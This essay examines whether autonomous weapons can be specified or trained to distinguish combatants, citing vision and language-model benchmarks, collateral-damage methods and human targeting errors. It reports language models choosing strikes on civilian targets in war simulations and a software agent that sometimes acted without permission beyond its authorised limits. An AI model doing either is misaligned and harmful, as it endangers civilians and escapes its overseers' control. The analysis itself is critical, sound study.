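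This is a more sensible design than one that classifies a silent film of someone walking. But the scenario is an illustration, not a measurement, and people can ignore warnings for innocent reasons. A man may be deaf, not know the language, or run the wrong way because a drone has just set off an explosion near him. An attacker can also stop at the warning and come back later. A deserter has a strong reason to keep walking, since he hopes to be safe at the post.

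An army could measure some of this with role players. Before each run, every volunteer would draw a sealed card telling him to attack, surrender, go home or scout the position, and the system would have to identify his card. Attackers should earn a bonus for fooling the system, and the testers should include people who don't understand the warnings. The trial would provide ground truth about each volunteer's instructions, which are closer to an intention than a rule about geometry is. But volunteers know that nobody will shoot them, so the trial would not reproduce the fear that helps make a farmer at dusk hard to tell from an attacker.

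## Whether learned models make a written specification unnecessary

An engineer with no definition of an attack could still use films of volunteers acting on sealed cards. She could label each film with the word on its card, then train a model on the labelled films to distinguish attackers from farmers. This suggests a reply to Ganascia, Tessier and Powers. Learned models find rifles in photographs even though nobody has written an adequate rule for doing so, and perhaps assessing a situation doesn't require a written rule either.

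Learned models remove the need for a human-readable description of objects such as tanks or rifles. Whether they also do this for combatants and intentions depends on what the engineer can use as labels and on how anyone would check the finished program.

### What training puts in place of the rule

The engineer starts with examples *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on, each with a label *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on. The training procedure then looks for weights *w* that make this total small:

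Σ loss( *f*<sub>*w*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>), *y*<sub>*i*</sub> )

The loss is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the label. The formula contains nothing about rifles, soldiers or the law, which enter through the examples and labels. If a clerk swapped the labels "farmer" and "infantryman", training would run as before, but the resulting weapon would identify farmers as infantrymen and shoot them.

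Ganascia and colleagues asked who would decide how to characterise the objects of interest, and who would choose which information the machine uses or ignores. Training a model answers neither question. To criticise a learned model as she would a written rule, an officer would have to review thousands of small decisions by the people who collected and labelled the pictures.

A label that suits one purpose can be wrong for another. *FR-GESTURE* (2026) is a set of recordings for teaching robots to follow the hand signals of firefighters and other rescuers. Raised hands are labelled "I need help", and the robot should respond by calling for support. On a battlefield, the same posture usually means surrender. A model trained on these recordings might recognise the posture perfectly, but the posture's meaning came from the people who drew up the list of signals.

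Definitions still matter when a model has learned from vast amounts of text and takes instructions in English. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026) describes a program that tagged threats in the speech of video clips. The first definition of a threat included giving orders, and the program tagged 715 lines, many of them ordinary commands in film dialogue. Limiting the definition to threats of violence cut the number to 129. An English definition like this is a readable specification, but it is too loose for anyone to prove that the program follows it.

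Labels are harder to obtain when people disagree about the right answer. Imagine that three officers watch each film of someone approaching the guard post, and the engineer uses the majority's verdict as the label. A well-trained model then estimates

P(most officers would say "attacker" | film)

which is different from the probability of an attack. If officers tend to mistake a frightened man's running for hostility, the model will learn to do the same. A test that uses labels from the same officers will count the mistake as a correct answer.

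### Could anybody build the training set?

Training sets for objects already exist, although the 2018 paper called it impossible to build a training set. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025), a survey of drones and language models, lists a military collection with 7,192 training images and five captions for each. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) describes a small, hand-labelled set that includes 100 poor-quality security-camera images to imitate difficult conditions. Civilian work helps too. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) points out that self-driving cars and weapons use very similar computer vision, which differs mainly in its training data.

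Even a dataset of objects can be biased. For *SAMChat* (2025), researchers collected aerial images of known or suspected military sites and had an imagery expert check them. The training set contained 101 military images and 200 civilian ones. All 101 were images that an existing model had already described with words such as "missile" or "silo". This selection provided usable captions but probably favoured the sites that are easiest to recognise.

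The labels were fairly secure, because a missile site doesn't move and an analyst can check the picture against other records. Protected signs also have fixed, public designs. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) includes a picture in which a standard detection program has marked the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. It describes the larger task, which includes recognising surrender and perhaps people who are out of the fight, as ranging from "easy to difficult, but not impossible". The picture shows that the method can work on clear markings, but gives no indication of how often it would fail on muddy ones.

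There is less data on surrender. FR-GESTURE shows rescuers gesturing from one to seven metres away, while the figure on the path is 150 metres away. An army could record its own volunteers surrendering at that range, by day and at dusk, with white cloths, raised hands or a rifle held up by the barrel, but the recordings would cover only the ways of surrendering that the organisers thought of.

*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) also proposes training a model, using the large amount of war video on the internet. Annotators would label people as combatants or non-combatants, with equal shares of day and night footage. The proposal treats every situation except active fighting as a sign of protection, so the model would learn to detect fighters and treat everyone else as protected. That default is sensible for a weapon, but an annotator who has only the video can't always tell a man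 carrying ammunition from a man carrying tools, so some of the labels the model learns from would be guesses.

The 2018 claim comes closest to being true for combatant status and intention. Armies have some outside evidence of these, such as prisoners' records, and sealed cards would provide more, but nothing comparable exists for most people in most footage. Sometimes the law is also unsettled, as in the case of the hacker who launched AI agents and left, so even a lawyer who knew every fact couldn't supply an uncontested label. "Impossible" is still too strong, because training a model doesn't require a label for every person. But training only on the clear cases leaves out the unclear ones, which a gun used at dusk will often encounter.

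### Recent tests on pictures and video

Models that take both images and text have improved quickly at recognising military targets. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (January 2025) compared 13 such models, none of them specially trained for the task. On one set of images, the older baseline model CLIP scored between 5 and 11, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 63 to 65 when the researchers had them reason step by step. Their makers have since released several newer generations, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

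Tests on violent or threatening behaviour have found stranger errors. In the 2026 study of violent video, one model described each clip in words for other programs to use. The researchers had told it to mention weapons, fire, vehicles or injuries only if they were visible. It ended 91 per cent of its descriptions with a sentence saying that none were, sometimes straight after describing a gun. As a result, the system recorded 11,188 contradictions between its programs. With a neutral instruction, only 6 per cent of the descriptions contained a negation, and 16 contradictions remained.

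The researchers found this error by checking the output by hand, and it was easy to repair. In a weapon, though, a similar sentence might set "armed" to false in a carefully written rule. The clips also came mostly from films, web videos and news, so the study can't show how well such a system would work with a camera at a guard post.

*Federated Learning for Video Violence Detection* (2025) tested several models on footage of crimes and found that they tended to classify doubtful cases as "normal", so they recognised nearly all the normal videos but missed some crimes. In an autonomous weapon, this tendency would work like the rule "if in doubt, don't fire". But nobody wrote that rule, so there is no guarantee that the next model, or the same model after more training, will behave this way.

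Researchers can give a learned model some of the readability of a written rule. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German defence-electronics company HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, gives the example of a fishing boat, seen through a submarine's periscope camera, that the software can't classify as military or civilian. A heat map, which colours the parts of the picture that influenced the result, shows that the boat's harpoon raised the score for "military". An officer can recognise that as a bad reason and discount it.

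This is useful because she can now criticise the program much as she would a rule. But a heat map explains only one result at a time, and doesn't show her what the software will rely on in the next picture. It also needs an officer to look at it. The white paper, which covers decision-support tools, recommends that a human remain the only decision-maker. A gun that fires by itself would have the harpoon problem with no officer to notice it.

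### Language models that choose targets

Language models seem to offer more than recognition, because they can take a description of a whole situation and recommend what to do. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) is a benchmark that tested three of them in simulated air conflicts. In each simulation, the same model ran all six countries for 14 turns. Every turn, each country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Each model played 30 simulations, ten in each of three regions.

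Drinkall used four measures. Two were counts of strikes on civilian targets, such as hospitals, and on dual-use targets, such as railway stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. The other two were the average and the worst expected number of civilian deaths from those strikes, which Drinkall estimated from past attacks.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | about two in three | about one in three | about one in six |
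| Civilian targets struck per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The average expected deaths per strike on these targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The only statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes was between Llama and Gemini.

Six countries could each take three actions in each of 14 turns, or 252 actions per simulation. Llama's civilian strikes were therefore at most about 1.4 per cent of the actions it could have taken in an average simulation. Half of the actions the models could choose from were strikes, which Drinkall thinks may have encouraged aggression. The study did not compare the models with human officers, and newer models have replaced all three. Still, even one deliberate strike on a refugee camp would be a grave crime, and two of the models averaged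 at least one strike on a civilian target per simulation.

The models also didn't need to recognise anything. The list of actions named the targets, with entries such as "Refugee Camp" and "Civilian Hospital". A single written constraint between the model and the simulation,

permit(*a*) → target(*a*) is not on the civilian list

would have reduced the civilian strikes to zero in all 90 simulations, whichever model was playing. When somebody has already supplied the predicate, a rule in the style of Arkin's governor is far more reliable than the learned judgement. The rule would not have stopped the strikes on railway stations, some of which could be lawful, and which require someone to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

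*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, most of them newer than Drinkall's, on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. It measured how often a model's recommendations complied with the law when the scenario gave the model an opportunity to break it. The rate was 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, 88.5 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 85 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was between 76 and 82 per cent for three large models with openly available weights, and between 31 and 39 for three small ones.

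The small models matter because a gun at a remote post may have no link to a data centre. Li and colleagues ran them on a laptop, where they took about half a minute to reach a decision, against a target of five seconds. Compressing the weights to save time and memory reduced the models' legal compliance, in one case from 31 per cent to 7.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 out of 1 for decision quality in open or desert terrain, but 0.80 in cities. All the models did worse in insurgencies, where fighters are hard to identify, than in wars between states.

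The exact percentages warrant caution because the three language models that marked the answers were also among the nine candidates. Two of these markers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, took first and second place. Models that mentioned more of the legal constraints also complied more often, so Li and colleagues attribute most violations to a failure to notice that a constraint applied. That may be right, but with only nine models, the pattern could mean that more capable models do better at both.

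Three experts in military law first broke the legal principles down into checklists for the marking. For proportionality, the checklist compared the expected military advantage with the expected harm, using past cases as a guide. The models were therefore marked against a written specification, which they were supposed to make unnecessary. The score of 92 per cent means little unless such checklists are good enough to judge a machine's decisions, and if they are, people have already written down a useful part of the law.

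In both benchmarks the models were also given a description of the situation in words, so they did not have to work out who was where. *Tactical Decision for Multi-UGV Confrontation with a Vision-Language Model-Based Commander* (2025), a study of simulated ground vehicles, concludes that even a lightweight language model can handle complicated reasoning "when supplied with accurate situational cues". Most of the difficulty at the guard post is in obtaining those cues.

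### What a test score covers

Engineers can prove some things about a learned model, such as that slightly brightening a particular picture won't change the output. But they can't prove that a weapon fires only at combatants if "combatant" is defined only by labelled examples, so confidence in that part of its behaviour has to come from testing.

Testing for rare mistakes takes a lot of trials. If a gun makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of mistakes is below roughly

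3 / *n*

To support a claim of fewer than one wrongful shot in 10,000 encounters, a developer needs about 30,000 test encounters with no wrongful shots. If the developer retrains the model after a mistake, the earlier encounters no longer count in full, because they tested different weights.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble what the gun will meet in use. When they don't, the result is called distribution shift. Say that the model misjudges 1 per cent of people by day and 20 per cent at dusk, and that 95 per cent of the test films show daylight. Its overall error rate in the test is

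0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20 ≈ 0.02

or 2 per cent. At a post where 60 per cent of the people come at dusk, the same model misjudges

0.40 × 0.01 + 0.60 × 0.20 ≈ 0.12

or 12 per cent. The engineer can correct for this if she knows about dusk and has enough films of it. She can't correct for snow if it never snowed during filming.

Such shifts occur even between similar datasets. *Frugal Federated Learning for Violence Detection* (2025) tested general-purpose models on two public sets of videos for detecting violence. The models did worse on the second set, which the researchers attributed to the models' sensitivity to the content of a particular dataset. Conditions in a war probably differ from those on a training ground much more than one set of surveillance videos differs from another.

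An enemy makes a model's errors more serious because he doesn't pick his cases at random. A model that is wrong 2 per cent of the time is good if those cases turn up by chance, but poor if the enemy can find out what they have in common, such as a kind of camouflage, a decoy or a pattern that hardly affects a human observer but changes the model's output. Human sentries have different blind spots from one another, whereas every gun with the same weights has the same weakness, so a disguise that works at one post will tend to work at all of them.

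Testers can play the enemy and find many of the simple tricks, but this gives no assurance about tricks they didn't think of. Written rules can also fail in cases nobody anticipated, as the Patriot's broad missile profile showed. But after the Patriot shot down the Tornado, investigators could read the criteria and recommend narrower ones. With a learned model, they could have added pictures of Tornados to the training data and tested again, but they couldn't have been sure what else had changed.

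### Written limits around a learned model

Specialists in formal methods, the branch of computer science that deals with specification and proof, don't claim that everything a machine does can be written down. Sogokon and colleagues describe how engineers specify parts. One of the British flying rules that researchers formalised forbids an aircraft to taxi without permission. Another common type of specification requires a vehicle to reach a place within a time *T* and to stay out of forbidden states along the way:

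◇<sub>[0,*T*]</sub> target and □<sub>[0,*T*]</sub> safe

An engineer could put similar limits around the gun:

□(fire → inSector and duringWatch and switchedOn and *f*<sub>*w*</sub>(picture) ≥ 0.9)

The first three conditions concern area, time and permission. If a separate, simple program checks them before passing on any order to fire, she can prove that the gun will fire only when they are met, whatever the model's weights are. Even if the learned model were useless or under an enemy's influence, the gun would never fire into the barracks or after the end of the watch. The fourth condition is just as precise, but it guarantees only that the model's score was high.

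An autonomous weapon can contain a component that nobody can specify and still have behaviour that people can partly specify and verify, which answers much of the original question. How useful this is again depends on who else is inside the limits. At the guard post, the farmers come down the path within the sector and during the watch, so the limits do not exclude them.

Sogokon and colleagues also describe specifications written as contracts, which set out what the engineers assume about the surroundings and what the machine is guaranteed to do if those assumptions hold. The commander's statement that everything in the valley matching the profile is a lawful target would be one such assumption. If it is written into the contract, whoever takes over the gun next month will know that they have to check whether it is true.

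For the part inside the limits, earlier researchers suggested certifying the machine as we certify the person who would otherwise do the job. Nobody has a formal specification of a good driver, so an examiner sits in the car, interprets the rules and watches for violations. An army could likewise put a sentry gun through the exercises it sets its human sentries, with an experienced sergeant as examiner.

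Comparing a learned model to a recruit is fair in one respect, since armies trust people whose judgement they can't write down. But a short driving test works for people because the examiner can assume so much about them. Someone who stops for a child on a crossing will almost certainly stop for a child in a carnival costume, so no examiner checks. A learned model that stops for the first child might not stop for the second, so it would need a much longer test than a recruit, including cases that would seem absurd in a test for people.

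Aviation regulators often state safety requirements as a rate, such as deaths per 100,000 flight hours. An army could similarly require fewer than a certain number of wrongful shootings per 10,000 encounters. That requirement would be exact, and the machine would not need to contain a definition of a combatant. Somebody would still have to decide which shootings were wrongful, and it is harder for investigators to agree on whether a dead man was a farmer than on whether an aircraft has crashed.

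The proof above applies if the written limits are in a separate program, but if they are instructions to a learned model, obeying them is another learned behaviour, which engineers can only test. OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, a general software agent and not a weapon. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported in September that the company had dropped the model's planned October release after internal tests in which it didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at keeping to users' limits, and sometimes continued without asking for permission.

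## How well humans make the same assessment

Ganascia, Tessier and Powers argued that the assessment people already make before an attack seems hard to put into mathematics. Human Rights Watch treats the human ability to make this assessment as the standard a machine would fail to reach. Arkin and other defenders of autonomous weapons reply that soldiers often get it wrong. There is decent evidence on whether experts agree with one another, but much less on how often they are right.

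### How many deaths are excessive?

Proportionality is a good judgement to test for consistency because researchers can give many people the same facts. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel describe an experiment in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (2019) with 289 academics who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. They later published it with two colleagues in the European Journal of International Law as *Unreliable protection* (2020).

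All participants read about the same war, in which state B has invaded state A without justification. After two weeks of heavy losses, A's army has a chance to attack. The target in one scenario is B's military headquarters, whose loss would have considerable strategic value, and in the other a fairly small air base, one of three, whose loss would have only tactical value. Both targets are near a densely populated area, and A has no way to gain the same advantage with less harm.

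Each participant judged both targets. They could answer that the attack was permissible only if it killed no civilians, or at almost any cost in civilian lives, or up to a number of deaths that they had to name. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer. The academics and officers chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, as people who know the law should. But the numbers they named varied enormously:

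| Civilian deaths allowed | Academics | Officers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters: median | 125 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Headquarters: middle half of answers | 50 to 500 | 30 to 200 | 10 to 100 |
| Air base: median | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Air base: middle half of answers | 15 to 100 | 20 to 100 | 12 to 100 |

A quarter of these academics would have accepted no more than 50 deaths for the headquarters, while another quarter would have accepted 500 or more. A few huge answers raised the officers' average to 11,448. Academics from different fields gave similar answers, as did officers with and without combat experience. But American academics and officers named higher numbers than the non-Americans and agreed less among themselves. Statman and colleagues measured disagreement by dividing the interquartile range by the median, and wanted a result of at most 1. For the headquarters, the result was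 1.15 for academics from outside the United States and 5.43 for American officers.

Both groups of experts tended to allow more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, so they weren't answering at random. The public did not reliably make this distinction. There was weak evidence that the order of the two scenarios influenced the academics, but none that it influenced the officers.

The table covers only participants who named a number. For the headquarters, these were 66 academics and 99 officers, less than half of each group. The scenarios also left the military advantage vague, and Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who comments on the experiment in the same publication, attributes part of the disagreement to different estimates of it. In the inequality *H* ≤ *k* × *A*, two officers may differ over the advantage *A*, over the harm *k* that each unit of it justifies, or over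 both, and the experiment can't distinguish between these cases. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, an article about the results, Sulitzeanu-Kenan said of the coefficient, "Nobody can actually say what this number should be."

Kremnitzer suggests expressing the advantage as lives saved on both sides wherever possible. *H* and *A* would then have the same unit. If destroying the air base would save 100 lives and kill 40 civilians, the officers would have to decide whether *k* is at least 0.4. The 100 would be a guess and *k* would still be a moral choice, but the officers would know whether they disagreed about the guess or about *k*.

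Amichai Cohen, another law professor, thinks the experiment looked for the wrong thing. In his view, the treaty's term "excessive" is deliberately vague, and the rule protects civilians mainly by obliging commanders to take care. They must gather intelligence, plan to reduce the harm, give a warning where possible, leave the decision to whoever knows most about the effects, and investigate afterwards. He points out that in the few cases where international courts convicted someone of breaking the rule, the attacker had not taken all these precautions.

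Cohen's version is easier to formalise than a number of deaths, since a program can check whether a warning went out. But a commander has to collect the information that a *reasonable* commander would collect, which again requires a judgement that nobody has specified. *In Bello Proportionality*, a follow-up article to the experiment, moves further from a formula and suggests using virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person deciding.

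Most experts agree about extreme cases. According to the table, about three quarters of the officers who named a number would accept 30 deaths for the headquarters, and about three quarters would reject anything above 200. An army could write rules for the extreme cases and refer everything in between to a person.

### The numbers armies already use

American forces have long calculated the expected harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out five levels of analysis. Analysts begin with an initial check of the target's surroundings, and the later levels consider guided weapons in general, then the particular weapon, then refinements to the attack. Reference tables give each weapon a radius within which it could cause unintended harm. If civilians or protected buildings are still at risk after four levels, the fifth estimates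 casualties. In outline, the calculation is:

expected casualties = people per unit of area × area affected × casualty factor

To take invented figures, 4 people per 1,000 square feet, 3,000 square feet affected and a factor of 0.5 give a casualty estimate of 6. The method is still taught, and a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) lists a casualty estimation worksheet among its materials.

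The calculation supplies *H* but not *A* or *k*. Under the instruction, commanders are to use the method when they evaluate proportionality themselves. French doctrine divides the work the same way. According to CICDE (2014), the French forces' doctrine centre, the estimate helps the decision-maker weigh the risk against the expected military advantage. The American method also largely takes the target's identity as given. The 2015 revision reworded one of its basic questions to reflect that positive identification is not primarily the analyst's responsibility.

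For some years the United States added a threshold, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If *N* is the threshold, the rule was

needsHigherApproval(*a*) ↔ *H*(*a*) > *N*

The trade paper Defense Daily traces its history. On the first day of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, a drone crew found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but he drove away after a military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around him weren't civilians. American commanders then wanted a number agreed in advance, so that such arguments wouldn't delay them.

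If a strike was likely to kill more than *N* civilians, the decision went to a higher commander, and in some cases to the defence secretary or the president. *N* was 30 in Iraq in 2003. During much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, though it would have been 30 for a target as important as Osama bin Laden. *N* therefore reflected the target's value, much as in Arkin's table.

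This rule is completely formal, but it only determines who makes the decision. A strike below the threshold could still be disproportionate if the target was nearly worthless, and one above it could be lawful. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who helped run the campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily that he had woken General Lloyd Austin at night to request authority for 15 deaths. Austin told him every time to do what he thought best, so the decision returned to Gersten.

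The Pentagon dropped the thresholds from its doctrine in 2018 because it had found them neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods of Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, disagreed and said there was strong evidence that lower thresholds led to better outcomes for civilians. A threshold can make commanders more careful even if it doesn't define proportionality.

The estimate of *H* may be poor. Larry Lewis of CNA, an American research organisation, told Defense Daily that predicted and actual harm differ, and that the Pentagon needs statistics to calibrate its tools. Marc Garlasco, who had worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, said that its planners used old census figures and that nobody ever checked the predicted deaths against the actual ones.

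In March 2017 an American aircraft bombed two snipers in a building in Mosul. According to the Pentagon, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike hadn't known the civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. A perfect rule for comparing *H* with *A* would also have permitted the strike, given the same estimate.

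### Mistaken identity

In other cases, forces attack the people they meant to attack but are wrong about who those people are. Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, used the American military's records of incidents to attribute roughly half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification.

The New York Times found smaller shares in the air war in Iraq and Syria. It obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties, and reported in 2021 that the military had cited misidentification in only 4 per cent of cases. At the sites its reporters visited, they judged it a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. Lewis's figure covers a different war, with more ground fighting, so the two counts don't conflict. But the gap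 between 4 and 17 per cent suggests that an air force can miss many of its own mistakes because nobody on the ground checks who the dead were.

None of these figures is an error rate, because that would also require the number of people soldiers assessed. Suppose that soldiers killed misidentified civilians in 50 incidents. If they had assessed 5,000 people, they made a fatal mistake about 1 per cent of the time, but if they had assessed 500,000, the rate was 0.01 per cent. Armies don't usually record the occasions when a sentry rightly lets a farmer pass. So there is good evidence that people make these mistakes, but no reliable error rate that a machine would have to beat.

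### A climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation compared the crew's testimony with the ship's recordings. An operator had reported an identification code associated with Iranian F-14s, but the recordings showed that the airliner was sending a civilian code. Crew members then called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, although according to the recordings it was climbing steadily.

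Fogarty attributed this to stress and to what he called "scenario fulfillment". Once the men believed a fighter was attacking, they unconsciously distorted the data to fit. The ship's large displays also didn't show altitude, so an operator had to read it as digits on a small screen and work out whether it was rising. The captain, Will Rogers, had under four minutes to decide whether to fire, during a gun battle, and relied on what his men told him. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if the ship's data had been his only source.

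The crew was wrong about something that is easy to write down:

descending(*x*, *t*) ↔ altitude(*x*, *t*) − altitude(*x*, *t* + 10 seconds) > *d*

A program that required this condition before firing would not have fired. The case is therefore good evidence that computers should do the parts of an assessment that depend on measurement. It is weaker evidence for letting them do the rest, because the ship's system didn't identify the aircraft as an airliner either. The human error wasn't inevitable, since the captain of a nearby American frigate, the *Sides*, was following the same aircraft and judged that it wasn't a threat, partly because he had picked up no signals from a fighter's radar.

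### A white Toyota in Kabul

Measurement mattered less in the Kabul case. On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. American forces expected another attack and had intelligence that it might involve a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. On 29 August, drone operators followed a white Corolla for about eight hours.

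The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. He gave colleagues lifts, collected a laptop bag and filled containers with water to take home. The people watching him mistook these errands for preparations to bomb the airport. When he reached his house, a missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated and blamed breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. He also said a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, but was easy to miss for anyone who wasn't looking for one. He found no violation of the law of war.

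Eight hours of watching could have made the assessment worse. Suppose the probability of an attack was 1 in 100 at the start, and the driver made eight stops, each as likely for an aid worker as for a bomber. By Bayes' rule, the probability should have stayed at 1 in 100. If the analysts instead thought each stop doubled the odds of an attack, they would have ended with odds of 256 to 99, a probability of about 72 per cent.

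It is hard to say whether a machine would have done better. The earlier bombing wouldn't have frightened it, and it might have detected the child. But a model that had learned that bombers load heavy containers into white cars could have made the same mistake, and repeated it with the next car. Said recommended that strike teams include someone whose job is to challenge the assessment. A second program could also do this, but it would add little if it had learned from the same examples as the first.

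### Reading intentions from movement

In both cases a military force misjudged an intention. Laboratory experiments show that people can infer intentions from surprisingly little information, though far from perfectly.

Philip Blythe, Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller published one such experiment in 1999. They had pairs of volunteers steer two insect-like figures around a screen with an assigned aim, such as chasing, fighting, courting or playing. Other people then watched only the movements and chose between six intentions. These observers were right about half the time, compared with one in six for guessing. Because the aims were assigned, the correct answers were known, as with the sealed cards in the trial suggested earlier for the guard post. But being right half the time is a very low standard for a weapon, and the volunteers were trying to act out their intentions, while an attacker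 tries to hide them.

A 2004 study by Tom Troscianko and colleagues provided a more realistic test, using 100 security camera clips from British streets. Eighteen stopped just before a fight or an act of vandalism, another 18 looked similar but led to nothing, and 64 showed ordinary scenes. Fifty professional camera operators and 50 novices rated how likely trouble was. Both groups could distinguish the clips that led to trouble from the others, including the similar ones, and performed about equally well. They seemed to rely especially on gestures and body position. Most of the professionals were men, and a second experiment left open whether women are better at this. Because the viewers gave ratings on a scale, the study shows that they did better than chance but doesn't give a single hit rate.

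Human Rights Watch's argument also mentions faces and voices, which a sentry can use at close range. The closest large body of evidence is on detecting lies. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from more than 24,000 people who had tried to tell lies from truthful statements, and found that they were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Most of the speakers had little at stake, and lying isn't the same as planning an attack, so the result applies only roughly to a checkpoint. Still, it counts against assuming that a soldier can tell a driver's intentions from his voice and expression.

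Humans therefore do have the ability that critics of autonomous weapons describe, but these experiments give no reason to think it is reliable enough to justify shooting on that basis alone. A careful sentry would first try to find out more, for instance by asking someone in the village.

### What error and disagreement imply

Human error doesn't show that machines would do better. If an officer is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, a program's error rate still has to be measured on the same cases. Those must include cases people get right, because a program that avoids every famous human mistake could still shoot farmers whom any sentry would have let pass.

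Error and disagreement also cause different problems for anyone trying to specify or train a weapon. The crew of the *Vincennes* was wrong about a fact that investigators later established. In principle, engineers can label such cases with what the investigators found instead of what the crew believed. These labels would be accurate, though few and expensive to produce.

Officers in the experiment who were given identical descriptions disagreed about how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in an attack on the headquarters, and no investigation could settle the number. An engineer therefore has no single function from facts to verdict to copy. She could write one for each officer or one for the median officer, but the median depends on whom she asks, since American officers tended to allow more deaths than Israeli ones.

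A learned model doesn't avoid this problem. The officers' median answer was 50, so if a strike were expected to kill slightly more than that, about half would approve it and half would refuse. In such cases, a model that predicts the verdict of a random officer can be right only about half the time, however much data it has. If the engineer trains it on majority verdicts, it may score close to 100 per cent, but only because she has counted nearly half of the officers as wrong.

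This also weakens one argument against autonomous weapons. If experts have no agreed answer in the middle range, critics can't fault a machine for failing to find the correct one. They can still reasonably object to building one disputed answer into thousands of weapons, because officers who disagree don't all make the same choice.

### Doubt, delay and responsibility

Defenders of human judgement can accept all this and still reply that a person does more than classify targets. A sentry can doubt what he thinks he has seen, wait for a better view, ask someone else, and be held responsible for what he does.

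The first three of these abilities matter largely because they improve accuracy, and engineers can build and test versions of each, such as a threshold for firing or a loudspeaker warning. People can currently ask a wider range of questions than machines can. But the crew of the *Vincennes* doubted too little, and in the Kabul case the operators waited eight hours without correcting their mistake. Doubt can also stop a legitimate strike. Gersten, who was present when the lawyer stopped the strike on Mullah Omar, was certain that the four people were bodyguards.

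Responsibility is mostly a separate matter from accuracy. Suchman describes human autonomy as legally accountable, and argues that designers should arrange people and machines so that somebody remains responsible. Drinkall identifies a related claim in the debate about human dignity, that decisions affecting people's fundamental rights must come from accountable human deliberation. If that claim is right, an autonomous gun would wrong the people it shot however accurate it was, though someone who cares only about the number of farmers killed would still choose it if it made half as many mistakes as a sentry.

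The two concerns overlap, because people who expect to answer for a mistake may take more care. But the American authorities disciplined nobody for either the *Vincennes* or Kabul, and Statman and colleagues think courts will rarely be justified in convicting anyone of a disproportionate attack, because experts disagree so much. Being answerable also means having to explain oneself, even without punishment. Investigators could ask the crew of the *Vincennes* what they had believed and why. If the gun at the guard post shoots a farmer, they can examine its records and ask the commander why she switched it on, but even if she had good reasons, she may be unable to say why it fired at him.

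## What the open letters claimed, and what has been built since

In July 2015, AI researchers claimed in an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that autonomous weapons were feasible within "years, not decades". By late 2026, more than eleven years had passed and there had been large drone wars in several countries, so the claim can now be compared with the record.

The comparison depends on what "feasible" means. In the weakest sense, a weapon is feasible if somebody can build it and use it. In a stronger sense, a commander must also be able to use it lawfully. She may be able to do this by confirming that everything that fits the target profile is a lawful target, as with the radars in the desert valley. She can't do that at the guard post, so the gun itself would have to determine who is on the path and what they intend.

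### What the two letters predicted

ICRAC's 2013 call is known for its doubts about target identification and situational awareness, but its signatories also saw a trend towards fully autonomous robots and expected armies to continue it. They attributed the trend to the military's wish for faster reactions and for machines that keep working when communications fail. They questioned only whether such robots could meet the legal requirements for using force.

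The 2015 letter doesn't contradict this, because it claimed only that deployment was feasible "practically if not legally".

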